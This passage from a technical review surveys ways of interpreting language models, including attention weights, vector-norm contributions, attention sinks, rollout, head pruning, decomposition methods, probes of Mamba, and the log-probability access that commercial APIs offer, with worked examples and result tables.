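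"Attention is not Explanation" also tests the expectation that different attention weights produce different predictions. It shuffles a trained model's attention weights, then searches for weights as different as possible from the originals that change the output by at most 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). Such weights often existed. In one negative review, the model gave much of its attention to "waste", but moving all of it to "was" left the prediction at 0.01.

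Shifting the attention weights can leave the output unchanged because a BiLSTM mixes context into every hidden state. Suppose θ · h is −4.6 for both "waste" and "was" because both hidden states already encode the reviewer's verdict. The prediction is then σ(−4.6), or 0.01, however the model divides its attention between the two words. One exception was a model that recognised diabetes from patients' records. Shifting its attention weights did change the output, perhaps because a few words were enough to identify the diagnosis.

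Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that the alternative weights did not come from any model. Jain and Wallace had detached the attention weights from the parameters that compute them and searched for alternatives separately for each text. An average film review has 179 words and the search had to keep only one number constant, so it was very likely to succeed. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention can offer an explanation without being the only one.

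Their own tests covered BiLSTMs on six of the two-way classification tasks. They first replaced the learned weights with equal ones. This made almost no difference on two sets of news texts, so they dropped those sets, since attention can hardly explain a prediction that does not need it. They then trained eight models from different random starts to see how much the weights vary from that alone. The weights were stable on short film-review sentences but varied widely for patients without diabetes, which makes the alternative weights in that group less remarkable.

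In a third test, they passed the weights to a simpler model that sees each word without its context. If the weights pick out useful words, they should help this model too. Finally, they trained complete adversarial models to make the same predictions as the original with different weights. The loss for each text was:

loss = difference in predictions − λ × difference in attention weights

The constant λ sets how hard the training pushes the weights apart. The scores below are F1, a measure of accuracy on the positive class for which 1 is perfect:

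| Task | BiLSTM, learned weights | BiLSTM, equal weights | Simple model, equal weights | Simple model, BiLSTM's weights | Simple model, adversary's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.404 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Type of anaemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.873 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| Film-review sentences | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.812 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
| Full film reviews | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.863 | 0.905 | 0.700 |

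The original weights helped the simple model on every task, whereas the adversary's weights made it much worse on both sets of film reviews. So the learned weights contain information about which words matter. But the adversarial models still matched the original predictions with clearly different weights, though less extreme ones than Jain and Wallace had found.

The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter distinguish a plausible explanation, which makes sense to a person, from a faithful one, which describes how the model reached its output. Their results support using attention as a plausible explanation when it improves the model, but they agree that alternative attention weights are a problem for anyone who wants the one faithful explanation. Jain and Wallace concede that gradients are not a ground truth for importance, and that the trained model might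 never produce the alternative weights they found.

Neither paper tested a transformer or a grammatical task, so their results don't bear directly on the heads in BERT. Clark and colleagues say they were studying what the model has learned, and that a head that tracks a syntactic relation is an interesting finding even if the model does not always use it. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) notes that both sides of the dispute relied mainly on experiments, which makes it risky to extend their conclusions to other architectures.

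*Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021) describes how Serrano and Smith (2019) looked for a better measure of a word's importance than its attention weight. They removed words and recorded how soon the model's decision flipped. Combining each weight with its gradient ranked the words better than the weight alone, which suggests that the weight is only part of a word's influence.

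### Why a weight is not a contribution

In a transformer, the missing part is easy to find in the formula for a head's output. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, write it as:

yᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ f(xⱼ), with f(x) = (xWⱽ + bⱽ)Wᴼ

Here xⱼ is the hidden state that token j brings into the layer. The head multiplies it by the matrix Wⱽ and adds the constants bⱽ to get the value vector, and a second matrix, Wᴼ, converts the result back to the size of a hidden state. The output therefore depends on the transformed vector f(xⱼ) as well as on the weight. Kobayashi and colleagues measure a token's contribution by the length of the product:

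contribution of token j = ‖αᵢⱼ f(xⱼ)‖

Suppose f(x) has length 1 for "keys" and 8 for "cabinet". With the weights from the first table, "keys" contributes 0.806 × 1 = 0.81 and "cabinet" contributes 0.109 × 8 = 0.87. A heat map would show "keys" as dominant even though "cabinet" adds slightly more to the output.

Differences this large do occur in BERT, where the lengths of the transformed vectors in the most variable head ranged from 0.96 to 12.66. But in a typical head they stay within about 22% of the average, which is too little to overturn a sevenfold difference in weight. Correcting for length matters most where the lengths vary systematically, and in BERT they vary with word frequency. Rarer words tend to have longer transformed vectors (a rank correlation of 0.75), while a word's weight is almost unrelated to its frequency (0.06). Raw weights therefore overstate the contribution of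 common words like "the" and "to".

Kobayashi and colleagues also compared the two measures on word alignment, a task with known answers. In a system that translates German into English, attention from the English words to the German ones should indicate which words correspond. The best layer had an alignment error rate of 29.8% using weights and 25.0% using vector lengths. The second rate is lower than that of one standard alignment program (28.4%) but higher than that of another (21.0%).

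Length is still an incomplete measure because it ignores direction. Two long vectors that point in opposite directions cancel out when the head adds them, and a long vector may point in a direction that has no effect on the verb.

### Attention sinks

The gap between a token's attention weight and its contribution is widest for tokens that carry little information. For example, BERT's input has a separator token at the end of each text segment. In Clark and colleagues' data, this token usually occurred twice in 128 tokens, so it would receive about 1/64 of the attention if attention were spread evenly. It received more than half in layers 6 to 10.

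Clark and colleagues propose that BERT's attention heads attend to the separator when their function does not apply to the current word. For example, the head that links direct objects to verbs mostly attends to the separator when the current word is not a noun. From layer 5 onwards, small changes in the attention to separators also have very little effect on BERT's predictions. The separator does not seem to gather a summary of the segment for other heads to read, since it gives over 90% of its attention to itself and the other separator rather than attending to the whole segment.

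The vector lengths support this explanation. Kobayashi and colleagues found that the more weight the separator receives, the shorter its transformed vector tends to be (rank correlation −0.69). A head can therefore put most of its weight on the separator and add almost nothing to the hidden state.

Researchers now call such tokens attention sinks, and the sinks are also common in current decoders. Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Order-Level Attention Similarity Across Language Models*, found them in models from the Qwen2, Gemma 2 and Llama 3 families. In Llama, the sink is the special token that marks the beginning of the text. The paper repeats an explanation from earlier work that the weights in a row must add up to 1 and none can be exactly zero, so a head has to assign its weight to some token even when it needs no information from other tokens.

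Sinks make weights harder to read. Suppose a start token with a score of 6 joins the first table. Its exponential is 403.43, so it takes 86% of the weight, and the share of "keys" falls from 81% to 12%. Analysts often leave out special tokens and compare only the real words, as Clark and colleagues did when they scored the heads. If they also rescale the remaining weights to add up to 1, "keys" returns to 81%. The rescaled heat map is then the same whether the head was linking the verb to its subject or doing almost nothing.

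### Tracing attention through the layers

A large weight on "cabinet" at layer 8 does not mean that the head is reading the word "cabinet". By then, the hidden state at that position also contains information from other words, perhaps including the plural number of "keys". To trace attention back to the original words, researchers have to combine the layers. Attention rollout, a method from 2020, does this by multiplying matrices:

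rollout = (A⁽ᴺ⁾ + I) … (A⁽²⁾ + I)(A⁽¹⁾ + I)

A⁽ⁿ⁾ contains the attention weights of layer n, averaged over its heads. The identity matrix I represents the part of each hidden state that bypasses attention unchanged. Suppose the attention weight from "cabinet" to "keys" is 0.5 in layer 1, and the weights from "rust" to "cabinet" and "keys" are 0.6 and 0.1 in layer 2. The route from "rust" to "keys" through "cabinet" then has a weight of 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, three times that of the direct route in layer 2.

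Multiplication also compounds the sinks. Liang and colleagues found that rollout concentrated nearly all the attention on a few unimportant tokens, whatever the text. They expanded the product and separated its terms by the number of attention steps they contain. The one-step term is simply the average of the weights over all layers. They then trained a parser on each version and measured how often it chose the correct head word:

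| Model | Rollout (%) | One-step average (%) |
|---|---|---|
| BERT base | 46.2 | 81.3 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 50.5 | 63.6 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 44.2 | 62.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 53.8 | 63.0 |

The crude average therefore gives the parser more syntactic information than rollout does, even though it doesn't trace information across layers. The averages are also similar across models. When Liang and colleagues used Llama-3.2-3B's map of a text to search for the most similar map from Qwen2-1.5B, they got the map of the same text 95.9% of the time. The similarity disappeared when they perturbed the models' parameters, so it comes from training.

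Neither version includes the feed-forward networks, which can strengthen, transform or erase what attention has brought in. In Gemma 2B, for example, the attention weights don't show the feed-forward neurons that use the subject's number to raise the scores of matching verb forms.

### Removing heads

A more direct way to find out whether a head matters is to switch it off and see how much worse the model performs. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, found that they could remove a large percentage of heads from trained models without a significant loss of performance. An interesting pattern in a head's weights therefore doesn't prove that the model depends on that head.

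Elena Voita and colleagues reached a similar result for machine translation in the same year. According to Clark and colleagues, Voita's team identified heads that follow syntax, position or rare words, and then pruned the model. Many heads were dispensable, but those that remained tended to have a recognisable function. This is the best evidence here that specialised heads contribute to a model's performance, at least in translation models. It also suggests that many of the heads nobody can interpret have little effect.

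Pruning can underestimate a head's importance. Clark and colleagues found that heads in the same layer of BERT often have similar attention patterns, so if one is removed, another may perform the same function. An average score can also hide damage to rare constructions. A model that could no longer handle attractors might still translate most sentences just as well, because most sentences have none.

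### Dividing up the prediction

More recent methods start from the prediction and work backwards. After "The keys to the cabinet", for example, they take the difference between the model's scores for "rust" and "rusts" and divide it among the preceding words. Attention weights cannot do this, because a decoder computes the same row of weights for "cabinet" whichever next word the researcher asks about.

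Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, compared three such methods. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) works backwards through the network one layer at a time, dividing each unit's credit among its inputs in proportion to their contributions. If a unit's value of 5 consists of 4 from one input and 1 from another, the first input gets 80% of the unit's credit. LRP treats the attention weights as fixed. A variant, AttnLRP, also passes credit to the queries and keys, which determine where the model attends. ALTI-Logit follows the vectors that attention adds, much as Kobayashi and colleagues do, but does not trace the output of the feed-forward networks any further back.

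The test used about 29,000 natural sentences in which a parser had identified the verb's subject. The figures below show how often the subject was among the two tokens with the most credit, counting only sentences where the model chose the right verb form. Arras and colleagues did not apply ALTI-Logit to BERT, which would have required redesigning the method.

| Model | ALTI-Logit (%) | LRP (%) | AttnLRP (%) | Gradient (%) | Random (%) |
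|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT base | – | 68.8 | 77.5 | 77.5 | 8.0 |
| GPT-2 small | 86.7 | 73.8 | 70.5 | 59.2 | 27.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 61.4 | 74.7 | 88.5 | 27.5 | 24.1 |

This comparison does not include raw attention weights. Arras and colleagues left out attention-based methods such as rollout because earlier studies had found them inferior to decomposition. The case for preferring decomposition to raw weights therefore depends on those studies and on what attention weights do not measure.

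The benchmark also assumes that when a model chooses the right verb, it does so because of the subject. If the model relied on some other clue, a method that correctly identified that clue would lose points. AttnLRP ranks first of the three methods on Llama but last on GPT-2. Arras and colleagues could not explain why, so a researcher with a new model can't safely choose a method in advance. Sinks may partly explain the difference. In sample sentences from a smaller Llama model, ALTI-Logit gave a lot of credit to the beginning-of-text token, while AttnLRP concentrated more on the subject.

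## Which architectures and questions each method suits

Behavioural probes need only a model's output. Probing classifiers and structural probes need a vector for each token, which almost every neural language model computes. Attention analysis needs attention weights, which some architectures don't have.

Early studies used behavioural probes, probing classifiers and structural probes on recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time and pass a running summary from each word to the next. Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg ran agreement tests on recurrent networks in 2016, and Giulianelli and colleagues trained classifiers on the hidden states of one in 2018. Hewitt and Manning used the same structural probe on BERT and on the recurrent network ELMo. Jain and Wallace studied attention in recurrent networks, but only in those with an added attention layer.

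*Mechanistic Interpretability for Understanding Language Abilities in Large Language Models* describes a shift since then from analyses that suit any model to methods designed for transformers. The reviews by Graichen and colleagues and López-Otal and colleagues cover only transformers. There is much less evidence about newer architectures.

### Encoders, decoders and models that write trees

Even among transformers, a behavioural score can depend on the type of model. Agarwal and colleagues compared models on BLiMP using summed log-probabilities for decoders and pseudo-log-likelihoods for encoders and encoder–decoders. Graichen and colleagues found that encoders tend to score higher than decoders on BLiMP, perhaps partly because an encoder scores each word using the words on both sides of it. Researchers have released pairs of encoders and decoders trained on the same text with the same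 recipe. Comparing models within a pair removes differences in training data, but the scoring methods still differ.

Some experimental models generate a syntax tree along with the words, and they need yet another way of scoring. Such a model gives a probability to a sentence together with one particular tree, but a minimal pair requires the probability of the sentence whatever its tree:

P(sentence) = Σ over trees P(sentence, tree)

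There are usually too many trees to sum the probabilities of them all, so *A Scaled-Up Empirical Study of Syntactic Language Models* (2026) sums the probabilities of 300 candidates per sentence from a separate parser. The total is too low if the parser misses a likely tree, so a sentence can lose the comparison because of the parser rather than the language model. Two candidates can also turn into the same sequence, which should count only once. The paper did not recalculate the scores of two model variants after removing such duplicates, and it marks those scores.

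Probes have a different problem with decoders, whose hidden state at each word reflects only that word and the ones before it. In "The old man the boats", "man" is a verb, but the decoder has processed only "The old man" at that point, so the word looks like a noun. A part-of-speech probe there will probably fail even if the model has parsed the sentence correctly by the end.

One solution is to read the last token, as Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) did in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*. They looked for units (single entries in the hidden states) whose activation differed most between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences in BLiMP. Reading the last token is better suited to studying a property of the whole sentence than to labelling individual words.

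Their results also varied a lot between decoders. They chose the top 1% of units using half the sentence pairs, set those units to zero, and tested the model on the other half. Accuracy fell by an average of 7.6 points across seven models, compared with 1.7 points when random units were zeroed. But the drop was 20.9 points in Gemma 3 4B and only 0.8 in DeepSeek 7B, so a result from one decoder is weak evidence about another.

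Tokenization is another problem because treebanks annotate words rather than tokens. *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026) averages the vectors of a word's pieces before training a structural probe. If a decoder's tokenizer splits "rusts" into "rust" and "s", the vector at "rust" can't contain information about the ending, and averaging dilutes the vector at "s", which can contain information about both pieces. A researcher could use only the last piece's vector instead. Since tokenizers split words differently, this choice can affect a comparison between models.

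### Probing a state-space model

State-space models replace attention with a recurrent state, a fixed-size memory that every token updates. In Mamba, the best known of these models, the amount of computation grows in proportion to the length of the text, whereas with attention it grows with the square of the length.

Behavioural tests need no adjustment for Mamba, because it predicts the next token as a transformer decoder does. *What is the Best Sequence Length for BABYLM?* (2025), for instance, uses the same tests, including BLiMP, for Mamba and for OPT, a family of transformers.

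Probing classifiers also transfer well. Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024), in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, compared Mamba 2.8B with BTLM-3B, a transformer trained on the same text. They fine-tuned both models on 11 tasks to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and incorrectly when it contained "Bob". They then trained linear probes to predict the correct answer on easy questions with Alice and tested the probes on hard questions with Bob.

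| Probe | Average AUROC, Mamba | Average AUROC, transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Difference between the class averages | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| A method without labels, trained on both contexts | 0.54 | 0.54 |

On average, the probes trained with labels worked at least as well on Mamba, even when the model's own answer was wrong, but results varied widely between tasks. On Mamba, logistic regression scored 0.97 on sentiment but 0.46, below chance, on modular addition. Mamba itself did poorly at modular addition with Alice, so the hidden states may have contained little information for a probe to find.

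These probes read the same kind of per-token vector as in a transformer and did not read the recurrent state, which could matter for subject-verb agreement. In a transformer, a later token can attend directly to "keys", but in Mamba any information from "keys" used to predict the verb has to pass through the recurrent state. A probe on the hidden state at "cabinet" might therefore miss a plural that the recurrent state preserves. Paulo and colleagues found that changing the recurrent state could steer the answers of Mamba and of RWKV, another recurrent model, so this state is worth probing.

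Layers are hard to compare across architectures. Hoang, Do and colleagues (2025) found in *A Comparative Analysis of Contextual Representation Flow* that transformers quickly make the vectors of different tokens more alike, while state-space models follow a different pattern. A researcher who finds syntax in the middle layers of a transformer should therefore still search every layer of a state-space model such as Mamba.

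### Attention weights for a model without attention

Mamba has no attention weights to read, but a researcher can calculate something similar. Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2024), in *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*, start from the rule that updates the recurrent state h and produces the output y:

hᵢ = Aᵢhᵢ₋₁ + Bᵢxᵢ and yᵢ = Cᵢhᵢ

Here xᵢ is the input from token i, Bᵢ sets how strongly it writes to the memory, Aᵢ sets how much of the old memory survives, and Cᵢ sets how the token reads the result. Substituting the first equation into itself repeatedly turns the output into a weighted sum of all inputs so far. The weight from token i to an earlier token j is:

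weight = Cᵢ × (Aᵢ × … × Aⱼ₊₁) × Bⱼ

Suppose the memory is a single number, "keys" writes with strength 1, "cabinet" reads with strength 2, and each update preserves 90% of the memory. Three updates separate the two words, so the weight from "cabinet" to "keys" is 2 × 0.9³ × 1 ≈ 1.46. If the update at "the" preserved only 10%, the weight would fall to 0.16. So a word in between can erase part of the connection, whereas in a transformer it can only take a share of the attention.

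These implicit weights are harder to interpret than ordinary ones because they can be negative and don't add up to 1, so they can't be read as shares. There are also far more of them. A transformer layer has one table of weights per head, while a Mamba layer has one for every memory entry in every channel (a channel is one dimension of the layer's vectors). Ali and colleagues compare a small image model with 384 channels to a transformer with three heads. With 16 memory entries per channel, a common setting, that makes 6,144 tables per layer instead of three. Averaging them produces a readable map, but positive and negative weights can cancel out. Ali and colleagues describe their explanation methods for image models and report results comparable to those for transformers. Their work leaves open whether any of these tables track subjects and verbs.

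The formula also covers only part of a Mamba layer. Before a token reaches the memory, a short convolution mixes it with the few tokens before it, so a weight on "the" may partly reflect the earlier word "keys". *Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation* (2024) adds the convolution and a later gating step to the calculation.

*Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models* (Arora, Rathi and colleagues, 2025) tested associative recall, in which a model sees pairs of items and must complete a pair when its first item reappears. Mamba did almost as well as the transformers, but it relied on its short convolution rather than its state-space part. Someone who read only the original implicit weights would have missed this mechanism. *Mamba-3* (2026) drops the separate convolution, so researchers need to check the calculation again for each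 version.

Hybrid models combine attention layers with state-space layers. Ordinary attention analysis covers only the attention layers, which are few in some hybrids, and misses the information that the state-space layers move between tokens. *Stateful Token Reduction for Long-Video Hybrid VLMs* (2026) derives implicit attention weights for the state-space layers (Mamba-2) of hybrids that process video, so in principle a researcher can study both kinds of layer. The two kinds have weights on different scales, though, so multiplying or averaging them across the whole model is risky.

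In *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers*, Wang, Tse and Zhu studied how transformers, state-space models and hybrids learn a task from examples in the prompt. The models could perform similarly while differing internally. The study suggests that Mamba-2 may not use function vectors, which represent the task inside a model and matter for this kind of learning in other models.

### Getting the states and weights out

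A transformer always computes attention weights, but the software may not store them. Fast implementations such as FlashAttention save time and memory by processing the scores in small blocks and never writing out the full matrix. Researchers who need the weights usually switch to a slower implementation that returns them.

Saving every attention weight is easy for short sentences. A model with 32 layers and 32 heads produces 36,864 weights for a text of six tokens. For 4,096 tokens it produces about 17 billion, which take 34 gigabytes at two bytes each. If the question concerns only one verb, it takes less memory to save the verb's query and the keys of the tokens it can attend to, and calculate only that row of weights.

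The storage needed for hidden states grows only in proportion to the length of the text, but a probing study may need a lot of text. With 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per hidden state, the hidden states for a million tokens take up 262 gigabytes. Most studies don't need all of them. To probe for the subject's number at "cabinet", a researcher can save the hidden states at just that position in each sentence.

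### Matching the question to the method

Even with full access to a suitable model, some methods can't address some questions. The table lists what each method would need.

| Question | Behavioural probe | Probing classifier | Structural probe | Attention analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | Indirectly, with minimal pairs that swap word classes | Yes, with a label for each word | No, a word class is not a distance | No, a word class is not a relation between tokens |
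| Full parse | Only piece by piece, with minimal pairs | Yes, with trees converted into labelled word pairs | Yes, with trees | Partly, with trees to check which links the heads match |
| Agreement | Yes, with minimal pairs | Partly, with labels for the subject's number | Partly, with trees, but only the link to the subject | Partly, with known subject–verb relations |
| Coreference | Partly, with minimal pairs where the pronoun's form settles the matter | Yes, with labelled pairs of expressions | Not in its standard form, which learns syntax trees | Yes, with known relations between expressions |
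| Factual recall | Yes, with prompts and known answers | Partly, with labels for the facts | No, a fact is not a tree | Partly, with known answers and the relation between the subject and the last token |
| Truthfulness | Partly, with true/false labels, but a false answer may be an honest error | Yes, with true/false labels | No, truth is not a distance | No, truth is not a relation between tokens |

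Probing classifiers cover the most rows because they can test for any property that has labels. Waldis, Perlitz and colleagues used them to build *Holmes*, a benchmark of linguistic phenomena.

A full parse is hard to get from a model's output because each minimal pair tests only a small part of the tree. In "The keys to the cabinet rust", choosing "rust" over "rusts" suggests that the model connects the verb to "keys". But "to" doesn't agree with anything, so the link between "to" and "cabinet" needs another test, such as deletion, which linguists often use to identify phrases. Deleting "to the cabinet" leaves a sentence, "The keys rust", but deleting only "the cabinet" leaves the fragment "The keys to rust". Comparing the probabilities of these two strings is unreliable because they differ in length and are not a minimal pair. Asking the model to write out the parse is another option, but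 a wrong answer might only mean that the model doesn't know the notation. Models that generate trees are an exception because the parse is part of their output.

Factual recall is hard to study with attention analysis because the answer isn't in the prompt. After "The capital of France is", a large weight on "France" shows where a head gets its information, but not whether that information includes "Paris". Attention knockout goes further by blocking the connection between two tokens at chosen layers and checking whether the answer becomes less probable. *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow* (Endy, Grosbard and colleagues) adapts it to Mamba-1 and Mamba-2 and traces how information about the subject moves through the model. Some patterns varied between Mamba models. Knockout is an intervention rather than a reading of the attention weights. It identifies the route a fact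 takes more directly than the place where the model stores it.

The necessary data may also not exist. Graichen and colleagues note that, even in English, BLiMP concentrates on phenomena that fit easily into minimal pairs. For Ukrainian, MultiBLiMP has pairs only for subject–verb agreement, so *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* needs new pairs for the other constructions it studies and uses agreement only as a control.

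A question can also assume a category that the model doesn't have. Kryvosheieva and colleagues found that subject–verb agreement shares more of its most responsive units with other kinds of agreement than with unrelated phenomena. The sets of sentence pairs that BLiMP groups under "quantifiers" shared few such units. Researchers can therefore reasonably ask where a model handles agreement, but the same question about quantifiers may need a separate answer for each construction.

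## What can be studied through an API and what needs the weights

Researchers may be unable to use a method that suits their question, because the companies behind the most capable models keep the weights private. Outsiders use these models through an API (application programming interface), which accepts text from a program and returns the model's output. Some APIs also return probabilities, and which probabilities they return limits the behavioural tests researchers can run.

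### Levels of access

| Access | What it allows | What a researcher loses without it |
|---|---|---|
| Generated text | Questions to the model, and counts of its answers | All testing |
| Log-probabilities of the top few output tokens | Comparing likely next words from a single response | The size of a preference, except as an estimate from many samples |
| Log-probabilities of any supplied text | Scoring whole sentences, as BLiMP requires | Exact scores for improbable words and for whatever follows them |
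| An embedding endpoint | Training a classifier on one vector per text | Any view of a model's vectors |
| Hidden states and attention weights | Probing classifiers, structural probes and attention analysis | Separate vectors for each word and layer |
| Permission to change internal states | Interventions | Evidence that the model uses what a probe finds |
| Training checkpoints | Repeating any of these tests at earlier stages of training | Evidence of when the model learned something |

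The embedding endpoint turns a whole text into a single vector, mainly for search. The vector normally comes from a different model than the chatbot. A researcher could train a classifier on such vectors to tell whether "The keys to the cabinet" has a plural subject, but the result would apply to the embedding model. A structural probe can't use these vectors because it needs one for each word.

Some companies also let customers fine-tune a model through the API, which changes the weights without revealing them. Customers can see how training affects the model's answers, but they can't change a hidden state's encoding of a subject from plural to singular, as Hao and Linzen did with BERT.

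Checkpoints are copies of the weights that developers save during training. Developers release many open-weight models only in final form, so researchers who study how models learn tend to use the few families that include checkpoints, such as Pythia, which has 154 for each model. A probe's random-weights baseline is easier to get than checkpoints because it requires only the architecture.

### Estimating a preference from text alone

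A tester who sees only generated text can still estimate probabilities by sampling. In the earlier example, a model gave "rust" a probability of 0.004 and "rusts" 0.001, so 1,000 sampled continuations would contain about four with "rust" and one with "rusts". With counts this small, "rust" would fail to appear more often than "rusts" about one time in eight. With 10,000 samples, the expected counts are 40 and 10, and "rust" would almost certainly appear more often. But testing all 67,000 BLiMP pairs at that rate would take 670 million samples.

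The tester could instead ask the model which verb is better in a single request, but answers to such metalinguistic prompts often differ from the model's probabilities.

### When "rusts" is missing from the list

The next level of access returns the most probable tokens at each position. According to OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, a reference page for developers, the list contains at most 20 tokens and sometimes fewer than the developer requested. Suppose it looks like this after "The keys to the cabinet" (invented numbers):

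| Rank | Token | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | are | 0.310 |
| 2 | were | 0.220 |
| … | … | … |
| 17 | rust | 0.004 |
| … | … | … |
| 20 | fit | 0.002 |
| Not in the list | rusts | Unknown |

"Rusts" can't be more probable than the last token in the list, so its probability is at most 0.002. "Rust" is therefore more probable, and the pair counts as correct. The difference in log-probability is at least ln(0.004 ÷ 0.002) = 0.69, but it could be much larger. If "rusts" had a probability of 0.001, as in the earlier example, the difference would be 1.39. The tester can report accuracy for this pair but not the size of the difference.

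If neither verb is on the list, the pair gives no result. Leaving such pairs out would bias the test towards common verbs, which models may well handle better.

Whole-sentence scores are unavailable even when both verbs are in the list. They require the probability of the full stop after "rusts", which the API returns only if the model itself writes "rusts", and it rarely will. If the tokenizer splits "rusts" into "rust" and "s", the entry for "rust" covers both verb forms and can't be used to compare them.

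OpenAI's API has a setting that gets round part of this problem. The logit bias lets a developer add a number b, up to 100, to the raw score of any chosen token before the model picks one. If the tester adds the same b to both verbs, their ratio stays the same while everything else becomes negligible:

P(rust with bias) = eᵇ P(rust) ÷ (eᵇ P(rust) + eᵇ P(rusts) + P(all others)) ≈ P(rust) ÷ (P(rust) + P(rusts))

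In the example, this is 0.004 ÷ 0.005, or 80%. OpenAI allows up to 128 responses per request, so a single request should give about 102 responses with "rust" and 26 with "rusts". The method only works if each verb is a single token and the model accepts the setting. Newer reasoning models accept fewer settings.

A chat model's API passes the tester's text to it as a message, and the model replies to the text instead of continuing it. The tester has to ask for a continuation, so even measuring probabilities this way involves some prompting.

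### What OpenAI, Google and Anthropic return

OpenAI's API used to let researchers read the probabilities that some models assigned to any text they chose. Hu and Levy did this with GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, but had to leave out ChatGPT and GPT-4 because OpenAI returned no token probabilities for its chat models. They report that OpenAI stopped giving log-probabilities for arbitrary tokens from gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct two days before a conference accepted their paper in 2023. They took this as a reason to develop and use open models.

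By December 2023, OpenAI's chat models returned log-probabilities, but only for output tokens and at most five alternatives per position, according to the company's *Using logprobs* (2023). The limit later rose to 20. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, brought new restrictions. The first GPT-5 models returned an error if a request asked for log-probabilities. GPT-5.2 returned them if developers switched reasoning off, according to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.2*.

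The same rule applies to GPT-6. However, OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* says reasoning can't be switched off in GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, the two models OpenAI recommends for the most complex work, so they return text only. Reasoning can be switched off in the cheaper GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.

Log-probabilities from a reasoning model would be hard to interpret anyway. The probability of an answer depends on the reasoning that comes before it, and the model could have reasoned in many ways:

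P(answer | prompt) = Σ over reasoning texts P(reasoning | prompt) × P(answer | prompt, reasoning)

The API could report only the last factor, for the one reasoning text the model happened to write. If that text ends by settling on "rust", the probability of "rust" in the answer will be close to 1, however likely "rust" was before the reasoning began. Switching reasoning off avoids this, but the tester then studies the model in a mode that many users never see.

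Google introduced log-probabilities for its Gemini models on Vertex AI, its cloud platform, in July 2025. Dong (2025) explains in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* that they cover the chosen token and its top alternatives. The documentation for LangChain, a software library that connects to Gemini, lists a range of 1 to 20 alternatives. Google's newer Interactions API does not provide log-probabilities. A developer who asked about this on Google's forum, in *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API*, was told that the omission is intentional. Another user complains in *Logprobs is not enabled for Gemini models* that access had been intermittent for almost a year.

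Anthropic's interface for requests in OpenAI's format ignores logit bias and requests for log-probabilities, according to the company's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*. It also returns only one response per request, so 10,000 samples take 10,000 requests. From Claude 4.7 on, developers can't lower the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses tokens. Researchers can still estimate probabilities from samples, because a temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged.

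| Model and interface | Log-probabilities in late 2026 | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | None | – |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Output tokens, with up to 20 alternatives | Reasoning switched off |
| Gemini on Vertex AI | Output tokens, with up to 20 alternatives | Not through the Interactions API |
| Claude, through the OpenAI-compatible interface | None | – |

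None of these interfaces scores a sentence the user supplies, so nobody outside the companies can use them to run BLiMP on these models in the standard way. The interfaces don't give access to hidden states or attention weights either.

APIs also make results hard to repeat. OpenAI set 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which many earlier studies used. Researchers can rerun a study on a downloaded model as long as someone still has the file.

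### Using an open-weight model instead

Researchers who need internal states usually study an open-weight model and hope that closed models work in a similar way. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models were about four months behind closed ones. Researchers can therefore probably find an open model about as capable as a fairly recent closed one, but the two may reach their answers in different ways.

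The models that researchers probe are further behind. In 2025, Agarwal and colleagues compared structural probes with BLiMP on models ranging from GPT-2, released in 2019, to Llama 3.2, released in September 2024, none with more than 8 billion parameters. López-Otal and colleagues exclude chat models from their review because they consider them modified models, much like fine-tuned ones. Applying the review's findings to a commercial chatbot therefore means assuming that results from open, raw models also hold for a closed model with post-training.

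Some findings from open models are more likely than others to transfer to closed ones. Agarwal and colleagues found that structural probes usually do best in the middle layers across many models from different developers, so it would be mildly surprising if a closed transformer were very different. Liang and colleagues likewise found that the averaged attention maps of Llama and Qwen models match closely. Details are less likely to transfer. For example, when Kryvosheieva and colleagues switched off grammar-related units, the effect was large in one open decoder and very small in another.

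A reasonable precaution is to give both models the same behavioural test and compare their errors as well as their scores. If attractors cause errors in the open model but not in the closed one, the open model is a poor guide to how the closed one handles agreement. If both models make the same errors, the evidence for a shared mechanism is stronger but not conclusive.

The choice of model also depends on what the researcher wants to claim. One open model is enough to show that a transformer can learn to mark the plural and treat the singular as a default, but showing that GPT-6 Astra does so requires evidence from Astra itself.

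### Labels, storage and computing

Access to the weights brings costs that an API user doesn't have:

| Method | Labels | Computing |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural probe | Minimal pairs, which templates can generate | One run per sentence for a decoder, or one per token for an encoder |
| Probing classifier | A label for each word or sentence | One run per sentence, then training for each layer |
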